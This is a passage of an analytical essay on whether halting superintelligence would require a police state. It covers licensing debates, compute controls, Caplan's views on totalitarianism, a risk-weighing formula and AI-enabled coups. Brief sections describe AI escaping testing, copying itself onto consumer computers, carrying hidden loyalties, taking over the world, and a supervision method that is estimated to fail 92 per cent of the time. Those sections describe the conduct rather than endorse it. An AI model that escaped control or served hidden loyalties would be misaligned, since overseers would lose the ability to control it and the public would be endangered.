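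Even with several projects, the approved researchers would have the best evidence on whether it was safe to lift the ban and a reason to prolong it, because they would lose their privileged position if it ended. They might instead want to lift it too early if they expected to be the first to launch. Independent reviewers could check their work, but only with access to the same systems.

### Safety standards instead of a definition

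A ban also needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball expected any definition to cover systems people would want. He imagined a model that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, does a century of science in a decade and beats every human lawyer and programmer. He expected such a model by about 2030 and didn't consider it inherently dangerous. He thought a ban would in practice fall on the model two generations ahead, so with GPT-5 on the market, the government would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7.

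Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A restaurant can't open until somebody has inspected the kitchen, and a drug company can't sell a medicine until independent experts have compared its benefits with its harms. An AI company would likewise have to show that its system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons and, if the system is very powerful, that the company can control it. The government would list unacceptable harms and leave the company to produce the evidence.

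Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that cause missing limbs would not have stopped a later drug that damaged the kidneys, whereas clinical trials can reveal many kinds of harm. He said thalidomide had injured more than a hundred thousand American babies, which is badly wrong. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved it for morning sickness, and most of the victims were born in Europe. The true history supports his case because it shows an approval rule working.

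Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now defending licensing rather than a ban, and that aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark agreed, but said the government ultimately wants a figure such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. He said a nuclear reactor company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, and may choose any design that achieves this. Ball doubted that anyone could make comparable statements about a system as general as a frontier model.

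The definition is thus a smaller obstacle than Ball suggested. Tegmark, however, understated how hard it is to measure the risk. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown because they know how the reactor works, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Tegmark and three students tried to calculate it for one popular method of control, in which people use AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, the method failed 92 per cent of the time. No company could pass Tegmark's test with that result, so the standard would in effect ban superintelligence but not weaker models.

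The licence might also avoid the monopoly Ball describes if companies need it only to release a model, since any of them could still build and study one. But a release licence wouldn't help if a model escaped during testing or someone stole its weights. The reactor company in Tegmark's example needs permission before it starts building, and a similar rule for AI would again raise the question of who gets permission.

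### Capture by the people whom AI displaces

Ball expects an AI regulator to do far more than prevent catastrophe. AI will threaten many established businesses and professions even when it works well, and he thinks their representatives will use the regulator as "a cudgel". A law first written to address loss of control might later also forbid models from causing job losses.

Ball illustrated his worry with a thought experiment. Suppose the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. Ball wouldn't support such a law, but it wouldn't concern him much, because he expects the justices would unanimously clear a useful GPT-7. If a board of union representatives and other interested parties instead had to decide whether the same model would be good for the economy, they might well block it.

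The signatories of the statement give him some evidence. Tegmark, who had spoken to many of them, agreed that they had very different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A coalition like this could get a law passed more easily than a small group of AI safety researchers could, but each part would have its own ideas about what the regulator should forbid.

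Tegmark answered that whether to have standards is a separate question from what they should contain. He would be content to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the American government. Both debaters could accept a narrow test, but they disagree about whether democratic politics would keep it narrow. One can check whether it stays narrow by comparing the permitted grounds for refusing a model when the law passes with those several years later.

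Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, expects rules to grow for another reason. He argues that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. That may happen, but stricter rules could also be a sensible response to more dangerous models. Rules that stayed just as strict after a feared danger failed to appear would be better evidence of a ratchet.

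### Who gains from a freeze

The leading AI companies might also profit from a mandate to prevent catastrophe. After several of their chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, smaller companies complained that it would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share," he told NPR, in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

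Whether this happens depends on what the law freezes. If every company has to stop where it is, the six-month gap becomes permanent. If the law sets a ceiling on capability, only the leaders have to stop at first, and Bellamy's institute could reach their present level in about six months at its current pace. A compute threshold might close the gap or preserve it, because it would stop the leaders but also a follower whose less efficient methods need more computing to get the same result.

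Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in particular to a "privately coordinated slowdown". A public law would meet that part of his objection, though the cost of complying with it could still favour large companies. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares a pause to India's "License Raj", under which businesses needed government permits for much of what they did. Big companies survived by hiring lawyers and befriending officials, and their permits gave them an advantage over everyone else. The article still accepts a substantial amount of regulation, in the form of guardrails for the largest frontier models, for autonomous systems with internet access and for AI tools connected to biological laboratories.

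Perplexity, another smaller company, told NPR that people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. This is fair, but the smaller companies have a commercial interest in the opposite policy. Market shares and the gap between the best model and the rest would be better evidence than either side's motives.

The Cato Institute (2026) instead objects to a pause because it fears that defenders against cyberattacks would lose their technological lead, which would be bad even if the government never abused its powers. It still takes loss of control seriously and wants evaluators to build better test environments.

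A market with three companies would make Sacks's forecast more likely to come true, even though it isn't itself a police state, because officials can pressure three companies more easily than thirty. Ball's worst case is a "rentier state", in which a small group controls a tool of violence without full democratic legitimacy, a middle class lives off its legal protections, and a large underclass has little power over its own life. He thinks this is very likely, and that licensing and many other forms of regulation make it substantially more likely. He worries about it more than about losing the AI race to China. But he expects AI to challenge the nation-state whatever governments do, so he can't treat an unregulated market as safe from tyranny.

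### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Governments already decide which medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors companies may sell. Anyone who thinks that government approval of AI models leads to tyranny should be able to explain why these existing regulators haven't led to it, or accept that the regulators are part of the problem.

*EA as Antichrist* quotes Thiel on the FDA, which in his view regulates drugs for the whole world because other countries defer to it. He says much the same of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company can't simply build a new kind of small reactor in Argentina, he argues, because people there won't trust their own regulators and will wait for the American ones. Both agencies are good examples of national regulators with worldwide influence, but they don't illustrate a step towards totalitarianism, since they gained that influence without a world government and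 have kept it for decades without a police state. Thiel may still be right that they have deprived the world of useful medicines and reactors.

Ball thinks the FDA needs deep reform, but he wouldn't abolish it. He complains that a regulator built around one set of assumptions is very hard to change. The FDA's trials measure average effects across large groups of patients, but many diseases now seem to vary so much between people that they need individual treatment. The people who run the trials have an interest in keeping them. An AI regulator might similarly preserve what officials believed about AI when they wrote the rules. Ball would rather treat AI like computers and software, and let standards develop from experience, lawsuits and demonstrated harm.

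Tegmark replied that learning from accidents worked for fire and cars but would be reckless with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence. Ball conceded that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still leave most victims without compensation. For such dangers he prefers controls at later steps, such as requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders for pathogens. Those controls don't help against a system that escapes human control altogether, but Ball puts the probability of that at roughly 0.01 per cent. Tegmark puts it above 90 per cent if governments do nothing. Few approval rules would be justified if Ball's estimate is right, but nearly all would be if Tegmark's is.

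The problems Ball raises therefore also apply to drug and aviation regulators, as he admits, and he thinks a large enough danger can justify accepting them. Sacks's fear of censorship is more specific to AI. An aviation regulator's power to ground planes gives it no influence over what passengers say. But chatbots answer questions about politics and religion for millions of people, and an official who can refuse to approve a chatbot may be able to change its answers. Legislators could reduce the risk of censorship by allowing refusals only for a short list of hazardous capabilities and by letting companies appeal to a court.

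## The case that a halt needs only ordinary powers, if it comes early

Most advocates of a halt think governments could stop dangerous AI with the kinds of power they already use on other industries, provided they start while frontier AI still depends on large, expensive equipment. They therefore reject the second premise, that only extreme state power could stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make this case in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their entry *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* begins by noting that governments already regulate a great deal. Governments have banned chemical weapons, and nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They argue that ending one research programme would greatly affect the AI industry but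 hardly change the power of the state. They still want a high bar for banning any technology, and think superintelligence easily clears it.

Proponents argue that the ban could be light because frontier training still depends on rare chips and a great deal of electricity. They say the average person would notice the controls no more than those on nuclear weapons technology. This is a good answer to the fear that a ban would reach everybody, but it is less reassuring for people who build AI for a living, since the ban would cover research towards smarter-than-human AI as well as the largest training runs.

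The ban would also apply to governments. In a 2023 article for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for no exceptions, even for militaries. That partly answers Dean Ball's fear of a monopoly, because if nobody may build superintelligence, no approved group can control it. But the answer fails if a legislature exempts its own intelligence agencies, and it doesn't settle who may do the research when the ban is lifted.

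### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replies to the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. He admits that any law rests on force, but distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force they can't. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, knows that the police won't come for them. Under his proposal, governments would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large models into a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. For nearly everyone, the only new prohibition would be on spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and a secret data centre.

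A well-drafted ban is predictable, unlike the improvised withdrawal of Claude Fable, but a predictable law can still take away a basic freedom. A ban on publishing better training methods would restrict speech even though it would be easy to understand and obey. Yudkowsky accepts that a law can be terribly unjust even if people can avoid breaking it, so he needs the ban to be narrow as well as clear.

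He cites the history of nuclear weapons as evidence. Treaties and inspections slowed their spread for decades, he writes, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring them. Nobody had to perform daily acts of obedience to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He concludes that people don't know that a ban on superintelligence would require tyranny, and shouldn't give up as if they did.

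The precedent supports that modest conclusion, but AI is a harder case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleagues Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, notes that most banned technologies offered only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful to economies and armies before its development has to stop. AI may also need closer monitoring, because the same data centres can do dangerous and harmless work, and inspectors may struggle to tell which is which. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial precedent. That treaty places no burden on the public, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

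### Why the timing matters

Yudkowsky and Soares say a ban would be no more invasive than nuclear controls, but only if the world "puts a stop to things now". They grant that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in perhaps ten years, but they argue that humanity doesn't have to let that happen.

Matthew Barnett's figures imply a similar period of nine or ten years before an ordinary person could afford the training, if progress continued at full speed. He saw this as a reason to expect a police state, while Yudkowsky and Soares use the same trend to argue for acting before costs fall that far.

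*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares an early plan with a late one to show how much the starting date could matter. Under the early plan, governments stop the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are large, costly and fragile, so rival states can check for themselves that the factories are idle. Monitoring existing chips and restricting research would help, but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. The plan would restrict the public's freedom very little, but it would cost an enormous amount of money. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was worth $4.5 trillion when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in April 2026.

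The late plan begins after AI has done substantial harm. Governments first deal with the emergency, then monitor computing worldwide, ban research that would make training cheaper, and limit the release of powerful models. Consumer computers would "hopefully" be exempt, but perhaps not if advanced models had already spread or training had become very cheap. If a rogue system had copied itself onto personal computers, last resorts might include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, though even these might not work.

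The amount of equipment grows in the meantime. The same paper cites forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Inspectors would have many more chips to find, though not a hundred times as many, because newer chips are more powerful.

Political resistance may grow too. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that AI able to do most skilled jobs would be so profitable that companies would lobby intensely against any halt. But Dickens also says that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a halt strongly enough to overcome the lobbyists. Officials would also find secret research much harder to catch if such AI let one person in a garage do work that once took a team of PhDs.

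The police-state argument therefore gives someone who fears both AI and tyranny a reason to act sooner, though it won't move someone who would never support a halt. Advocates who use it this way also make a large concession, because the critics may be right about what a halt would take if governments wait long enough. Advocates therefore can't promise that a ban will always need only ordinary powers. Their case also depends on whether it is still early, and that depends on how long governments will be able to detect dangerous training from outside.

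### Building the switch before using it

Because few governments want to halt AI now, Barnett and Scher propose that they first build the means to do so, which they call an "Off Switch". It consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to a halt, and governments that disagree about the risk of losing control of AI could still want it to counter terrorism or the spread of dangerous models. It could also let officials stop one kind of activity without stopping the rest.

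An authority that can shut down AI everywhere could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher would guard against this with a treaty that places the same duties on every member and has the members enforce it together. They expect this to be safer than a halt imposed by one country that had won the race to superintelligence, because that country would be accountable to nobody.

They also rate the risk of "bad lock-in", where the world gets stuck with something harmful such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate this risk high if the United States races for dominance, and medium for both a halt and today's light regulation. Because a halt and light regulation get the same lock-in rating, their case for a halt over the present course rests on its lower risks of war, misuse and loss of control. The ratings are their own judgements, and someone more worried about world institutions could reasonably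 rate a halt worse.

The safeguards are also unfinished. Barnett and Scher list as open questions who should control the switch and how to prevent anyone from seizing it illegitimately. They suggest that a minimal first version might operate only within the United States. That version may be the easiest to build, but it would lack the collective control that is supposed to protect against authoritarian use.

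*Technical Requirements* grades the tools for a halt by how ready they are. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The grades date from July 2025.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Chip makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | Data-centre operators | High |
| Building usage controls into chips | Makers and owners of new AI chips | Low |
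| Using AI systems as auditors | AI developers | Low |
| Tracking key researchers | Individual scientists | High |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Potentially anyone with a computer | Low |

Tools for monitoring data centres are ready to use, which is consistent with the claim that an early halt needs only ordinary powers. But tools for tracking researchers are just as ready, while automated auditors, which might catch forbidden work without exposing everything else a company does, don't exist yet. A government that improvised a halt in an emergency could therefore track researchers but couldn't use the less intrusive auditors. This is a good reason to develop the auditors early, even for people who hope never to use them.

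### Limits that states enforce themselves

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more decentralised arrangement. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at least equal to that of top human experts. Companies could still build systems that lack one of these properties, such as a very capable scientific tool that can't act on its own.

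National governments would require companies to measure and report the computing they use to train and run models, and would set hard caps on both. Security features in chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of safer systems would be shielded from that liability, while the most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone could build them.

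States could start with their own laws and later agree common limits by treaty, as they do with nuclear weapons, out of both self-interest and common interest. No world government would have to replace them. Most of the powers involved are familiar, and courts already handle liability. The least familiar part is a cap built into chips. Officials would not have to watch what each user does, but someone would have to be able to set and change the cap, which would give them influence over every machine that contains the chip. The technology also has the lowest readiness grade in *Technical Requirements*, so Aguirre's full system could not start as soon as his reporting rules could.

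### Acting on weaker evidence

The earlier governments act, the less they know about the danger. Robin Hanson makes this objection in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some region for a time, and that on average those regions have suffered for it. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad. He doesn't think its novelty is enough, since most big changes were unprecedented in some way.

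In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of AI Impacts, answers people who accept the danger but want to wait. She argues that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, because a halt takes time to arrange and capabilities rise in the meantime. By the time people are confident that current models are dangerous, it will be very late to start. She also thinks that one pause would make the next much easier, because governments would have the machinery and the public would no longer believe that AI can't be stopped.

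Commenters on Grace's post disputed both points. One thought the American government could get most of the way to a domestic halt just by telling the large companies to stop, as the controls on Claude Fable suggested. Another expected an international agreement to take years, with a failed first round of talks and a start date two years after the treaty. They can both be right, since the first was describing a single country. On whether practice would make a second pause easier, one commenter noted that Covid restrictions had left many people more hostile to such measures. Another thought an early pause was as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to raise it, because the early pause might let China catch up or seem pointless to voters.

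Grace's argument about delay is the stronger of the two. It means that governments can't wait for conclusive evidence and still expect to act in time, though it doesn't prove that they should halt AI today.

The natural compromise is to prepare now for a possible slowdown later. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan similarly recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears proved overblown.

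These steps need much less evidence than a halt does, but they don't stop the cost of training from falling. A government could register every large data centre, wait ten years for better evidence, and then find that dangerous training no longer needed a large data centre. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that control over chips may not remain useful, so a government that builds the ability to halt training but doesn't use it may gradually lose it.

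### From the first year to the tenth

A halt that begins with a few inspectors may need much more enforcement after a decade. At the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold improvement each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two after ten years, which would fit under a desk. If the halt slowed research to a quarter of that rate, the same run would still need about 6,400 chips, which require a building and an industrial power supply.

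This calculation includes only better methods, so a ban on new chips would not change it. The result depends mostly on how much research slows, and whether it would slow enough without limits on research itself is a separate dispute. Governments would have more time if the dangerous level were well above today's models, and less if a higher estimate of algorithmic progress were right.

The halt might also end before it became intrusive, though Hanson doubts it. He says committees told to hold off on a change until it seems good have typically blocked it indefinitely, and he has never seen one go on to allow it. He finds the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge", and expects people to learn little about AI during the pause.

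Drug regulators are a partial counterexample, since they hold back new medicines until the evidence satisfies them and then approve many. But they judge one product at a time and can compare it with many similar ones. Dickens expects profits to make a halt hard to start, and those profits would also give companies a strong reason to lobby for its end. Rodriguez notes that researchers could keep studying existing models, so some learning would continue.

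Governments could also let a halt lapse if enforcing it required searching people's homes. They would then have gained several years with little loss of freedom, and those years may be enough if the main need is better security or more time to negotiate. But Barnett and Scher think that making powerful AI safe may take decades of research. If they are right, governments might have to choose between intrusive enforcement and lifting the halt before the research is done.

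## Weighing the risk of tyranny against the risk from AI

Even if a halt required a police state, it wouldn't follow that governments should let AI development continue. The critic still needs the third premise, that such power is unacceptable or as bad as the danger. Almost everyone agrees that a police state would be terrible, but people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would be worse and how sure anyone must be that one is coming to justify such power.

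Some writers would accept extreme state power under certain conditions. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom allows that a system of preventive policing might raise the risk of totalitarianism and still be worth building, if nothing else could keep individuals from destroying civilisation. He adds that building a careful system in calm times might lower that risk, since frightened governments might otherwise rush to build a worse one. Matthew Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he explains in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* why he wasn't convinced in 2023 that one was. GPT-4 seemed to him to follow most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, which counted against the older fear that people could never specify their values to a machine. He thought the argument that an AI might hide its intentions was sound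 in theory but had little evidence to support it.

GPT-4 was a chatbot that mostly answered questions, so its good behavior is weak evidence about later systems that work on their own for hours. Barnett's demand for strong evidence is easier to defend, but Katja Grace's argument about timing implies a risk in waiting for it, since by the time the danger is clearly imminent, it may be too late to stop it.

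For other people, no such evidence would be enough. In online debates about a pause, some argue that extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian world. They say that anyone willing to risk such a world has never lived in one, and others usually reply that nobody has experienced extinction either.

### A formula for the comparison

Anyone who takes both dangers seriously can set them side by side. Count an AI catastrophe as a loss of 1 and lasting tyranny as a loss of *k*, so that *k* is how bad tyranny is relative to catastrophe. Let *C* be the probability of catastrophe and *T* the probability of lasting tyranny. The expected loss is then *C* + *kT*. Leaving aside the benefits that a halt would delay, a halt is better when

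*C*(no halt) − *C*(halt) > *k* × [*T*(halt) − *T*(no halt)]

In words, the cut in catastrophe risk has to exceed *k* times the added risk of lasting tyranny.

Suppose that tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, so *k* is 0.5, and that a halt adds 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The right-hand side is then 2.5, so the halt passes if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 points but fails if it cuts it by only 2. Even the 10-point cut would fail if *k* were above 2, meaning that tyranny was more than twice as bad as catastrophe.

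Nobody has measured the risk from AI, the effect of a halt on it, or the chance that a halt would end in tyranny, so these inputs are guesses, and *k* is a moral judgement that no measurement could settle. The formula can still show which guesses matter most. At Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01 per cent for loss of control, no halt could cut that risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, and at a *k* of 0.5 an added tyranny risk of 0.02 points would cancel the gain. At Max Tegmark's estimate of more than 90 per cent and the same *k*, a halt that removed the whole risk would be justified under the formula even if it were certain to end in lasting tyranny, because the gain of more than 90 points would exceed the weighted tyranny risk of 50.

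### Why a world tyranny might never fall

How bad a tyranny is depends heavily on how long it lasts. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human behaviour by force, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mostly just tries to stay in power. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

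Caplan thinks it largely was. It took foreign armies to remove the Nazis, and he sees every reason to think that Hitler would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. It softened after they died because their successors would no longer accept the harm it caused. Caplan's main explanation is that senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually become easy to overthrow.

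A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because it would have no freer rival to unsettle its officials or overtake it, and so could stagnate for centuries.

By this reasoning, world government is a greater danger than surveillance, although much of the debate about halts concerns surveillance. Caplan accepts that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent, but he doubts it would make the regime last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year is enough to keep a country afraid. He sees a greater threat to regimes in a secret doubter who rises to the top. If he is right, a halt enforced by many independent countries, even intrusively, would carry much less risk of permanent tyranny than one enforced by a single world authority.

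Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall. He admits that the figures involve guesswork, but he offers them because it is hard to see how much people disagree when they use words like "serious".

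On Caplan's figures, a halt that led to a single world government would add 20 points to his general estimate. With *k* at 0.5 in the formula, the halt would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 points to be worthwhile. This calculation is crude because Caplan imagined countries merging gradually over centuries, roughly as the European Union has grown, and a world state that began as an AI treaty might be more or less dangerous. It still shows how much depends on whether a halt merges countries or only binds them to common rules.

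Caplan also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put *k* above 1. That judgement applies only to a regime that never falls, but his 5 per cent estimate covers any regime that lasts at least a thousand years, so the two shouldn't be combined. A regime that fell after a thousand years would leave people alive to build something better. The chance of one that never fell must be lower than 5 per cent, and Caplan doesn't say how much lower.

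He also does not treat the horror of tyranny as decisive. If humanity really is doomed without drastic action, he writes, a small probability of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". He objects to people who claim to know that humanity is doomed. In a post on Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could prepare the way for the greater threat. He thinks history favours moderation, since many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. The comparison helps less with AI, because poverty in those countries shrank as their economies grew, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to increase as development continues.

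A totalitarian state might also be bad at preventing the catastrophe. People under such a government are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan notes that these regimes do well at goals they can reach by brute force, and that Stalin built nuclear weapons with amazing speed. A tyranny that came to power by stopping AI might miss a secret project, or might later decide to build the technology for itself. In either case, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than its justification assumed.

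### Human tyrants and AI rulers

The value of *k* depends on the kind of catastrophe as well as the kind of tyranny. Some people fear that AI would kill everyone, and others that it would take control but leave people alive. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a person who uses AI to seize it. He leans towards thinking the person would be worse, but calls the piece a rough research note.

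Davidson reasons that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Someone who takes over the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and more capable of sadism or revenge than an AI would be. However, if an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values might be stranger than any human's. Davidson also expects future systems to spend much more of their training completing tasks for automatic rewards, which may make them productive without making them kind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the note recalled that several people had already concluded that human takeover was probably better.

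In Davidson's comparison, the tyrant rules with superintelligent AI. A government that enforced a halt would not have such AI unless it exempted itself. His note therefore applies more to tyranny that might arise if AI development continued than to tyranny that a halt might cause, and using the same *k* for both could be a mistake.

### How AI could threaten liberty without a halt

The worked examples assumed that a halt adds to the risk of tyranny. But if unrestrained AI also threatens liberty, a halt might reduce the total risk of tyranny. The right-hand side of the formula would then be negative, and a halt would pass even if it barely affected the risk of catastrophe. A halt that cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 points and the risk of tyranny by 3 would pass, because 2 is greater than −1.5. Raising *k* would strengthen the case for it. Someone who thinks that no catastrophe could be as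 bad as tyranny therefore can't reject a halt without deciding which course makes tyranny more likely.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems doing the same work could remove that check. A head of state might staff the army and civil service with systems loyal only to him, or a developer might build hidden loyalties into models that the government later adopts. Such systems could also solve the succession problem that Caplan describes, since they would not retire or lose faith.

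Caplan considered an earlier version of this danger, Bostrom's 2006 suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that no country could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes the leading developer's advantage as a few months, so Caplan's reply is still some reason to doubt that one country could conquer the world. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a coup at home could succeed, because the plotters only need an advantage over their own country's courts, police and opposition.

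A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the risks of tyranny and catastrophe are connected. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. That would make it much easier for an AI with aims of its own to take over. The formula counts the two risks separately, so it undervalues a halt that prevents such a coup.

AI has also dramatically reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), although it did not create authoritarian practices. In the tests reported in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. One request was for a system to recognise faces in 500 live camera feeds at once, and ChatGPT gave details of the design, hardware and network. A powerful state already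 employs engineers who can do this, so it would gain less from such help than a small police force with little expertise would.

These findings concern models that people can already use and that would stay in use during a halt. This is a large part of the reply to the argument from liberty. Under a state-run halt, governments would keep their cameras, data and existing models, and would gain new powers over computing. An exemption for national security would make matters worse. Bostrom warns that it could push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.

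The reply is strong against a national moratorium that exempts the army and the intelligence agencies. It is weaker against a ban that also binds governments, because no leader could then use new, more capable models to replace reluctant soldiers. Bostrom similarly thinks that an international prohibition on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of the risk of militarisation and of "self-coups", in which leaders already in office seize unlimited power. But he also says that the system for enforcing it might eventually lead towards global totalitarianism. The ban that best protects people from their own government may therefore need the most powerful international institutions to enforce it.

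### When drastic measures add to the danger

Advocates of a halt often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and a ban to taking bullets out of the gun. Some critics of controls on computing reply that drastic measures add other risks. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power, and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. That would itself be a catastrophe, and it would be more likely if the controls began while democracies were already weakening.

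These critics also reject the comparison with nuclear materials. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors don't need to monitor electricity users to make sure that a power station isn't supplying a weapons programme. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the critics know of no technical method that would block only dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. They therefore expect strict controls to intrude on people and businesses generally.

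How far this objection applies depends on what officials need to see. A rule against very large training runs may require them to know who owns thousands of chips and roughly what the chips are doing. A rule against dangerous uses of finished models would require them to look at what individual users ask for, and for that kind of rule the comparison with uranium does fail. The critics themselves accept some export controls and rules that make companies check who their customers are. They argue that stricter controls carry more risk, which is a reason to prefer a less strict halt but doesn't show that every halt fails the test.

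Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a strong control apparatus that moves the future in "a more totalitarian direction", but most of it concerns other problems. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries, accusations of cheating might start a conflict, or capabilities might jump suddenly when the pause ends. In any of these cases, the halt might reduce the risk of catastrophe very little, or even increase it, while still adding to the risk of tyranny.

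Supporters of a pause answer that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that the possibility of failure doesn't make it safer to race ahead. They are right that the list doesn't show racing ahead to be safer. But a government has to choose a policy before it knows whether the policy will work, so the risk reduction it enters in the formula should already account for the chance of failure.

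### Putting the delayed benefits back

The formula leaves out the benefits of AI, and Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much they can matter. He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it at once and never launching it, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would raise average remaining life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

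Some delay is worthwhile when waiting makes the technology safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and a little over nine years when it is 50 per cent. In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system, so he favours moving quickly towards it and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a halt before the dangerous system exists is too early, though that kind of halt needs the least surveillance.

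Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

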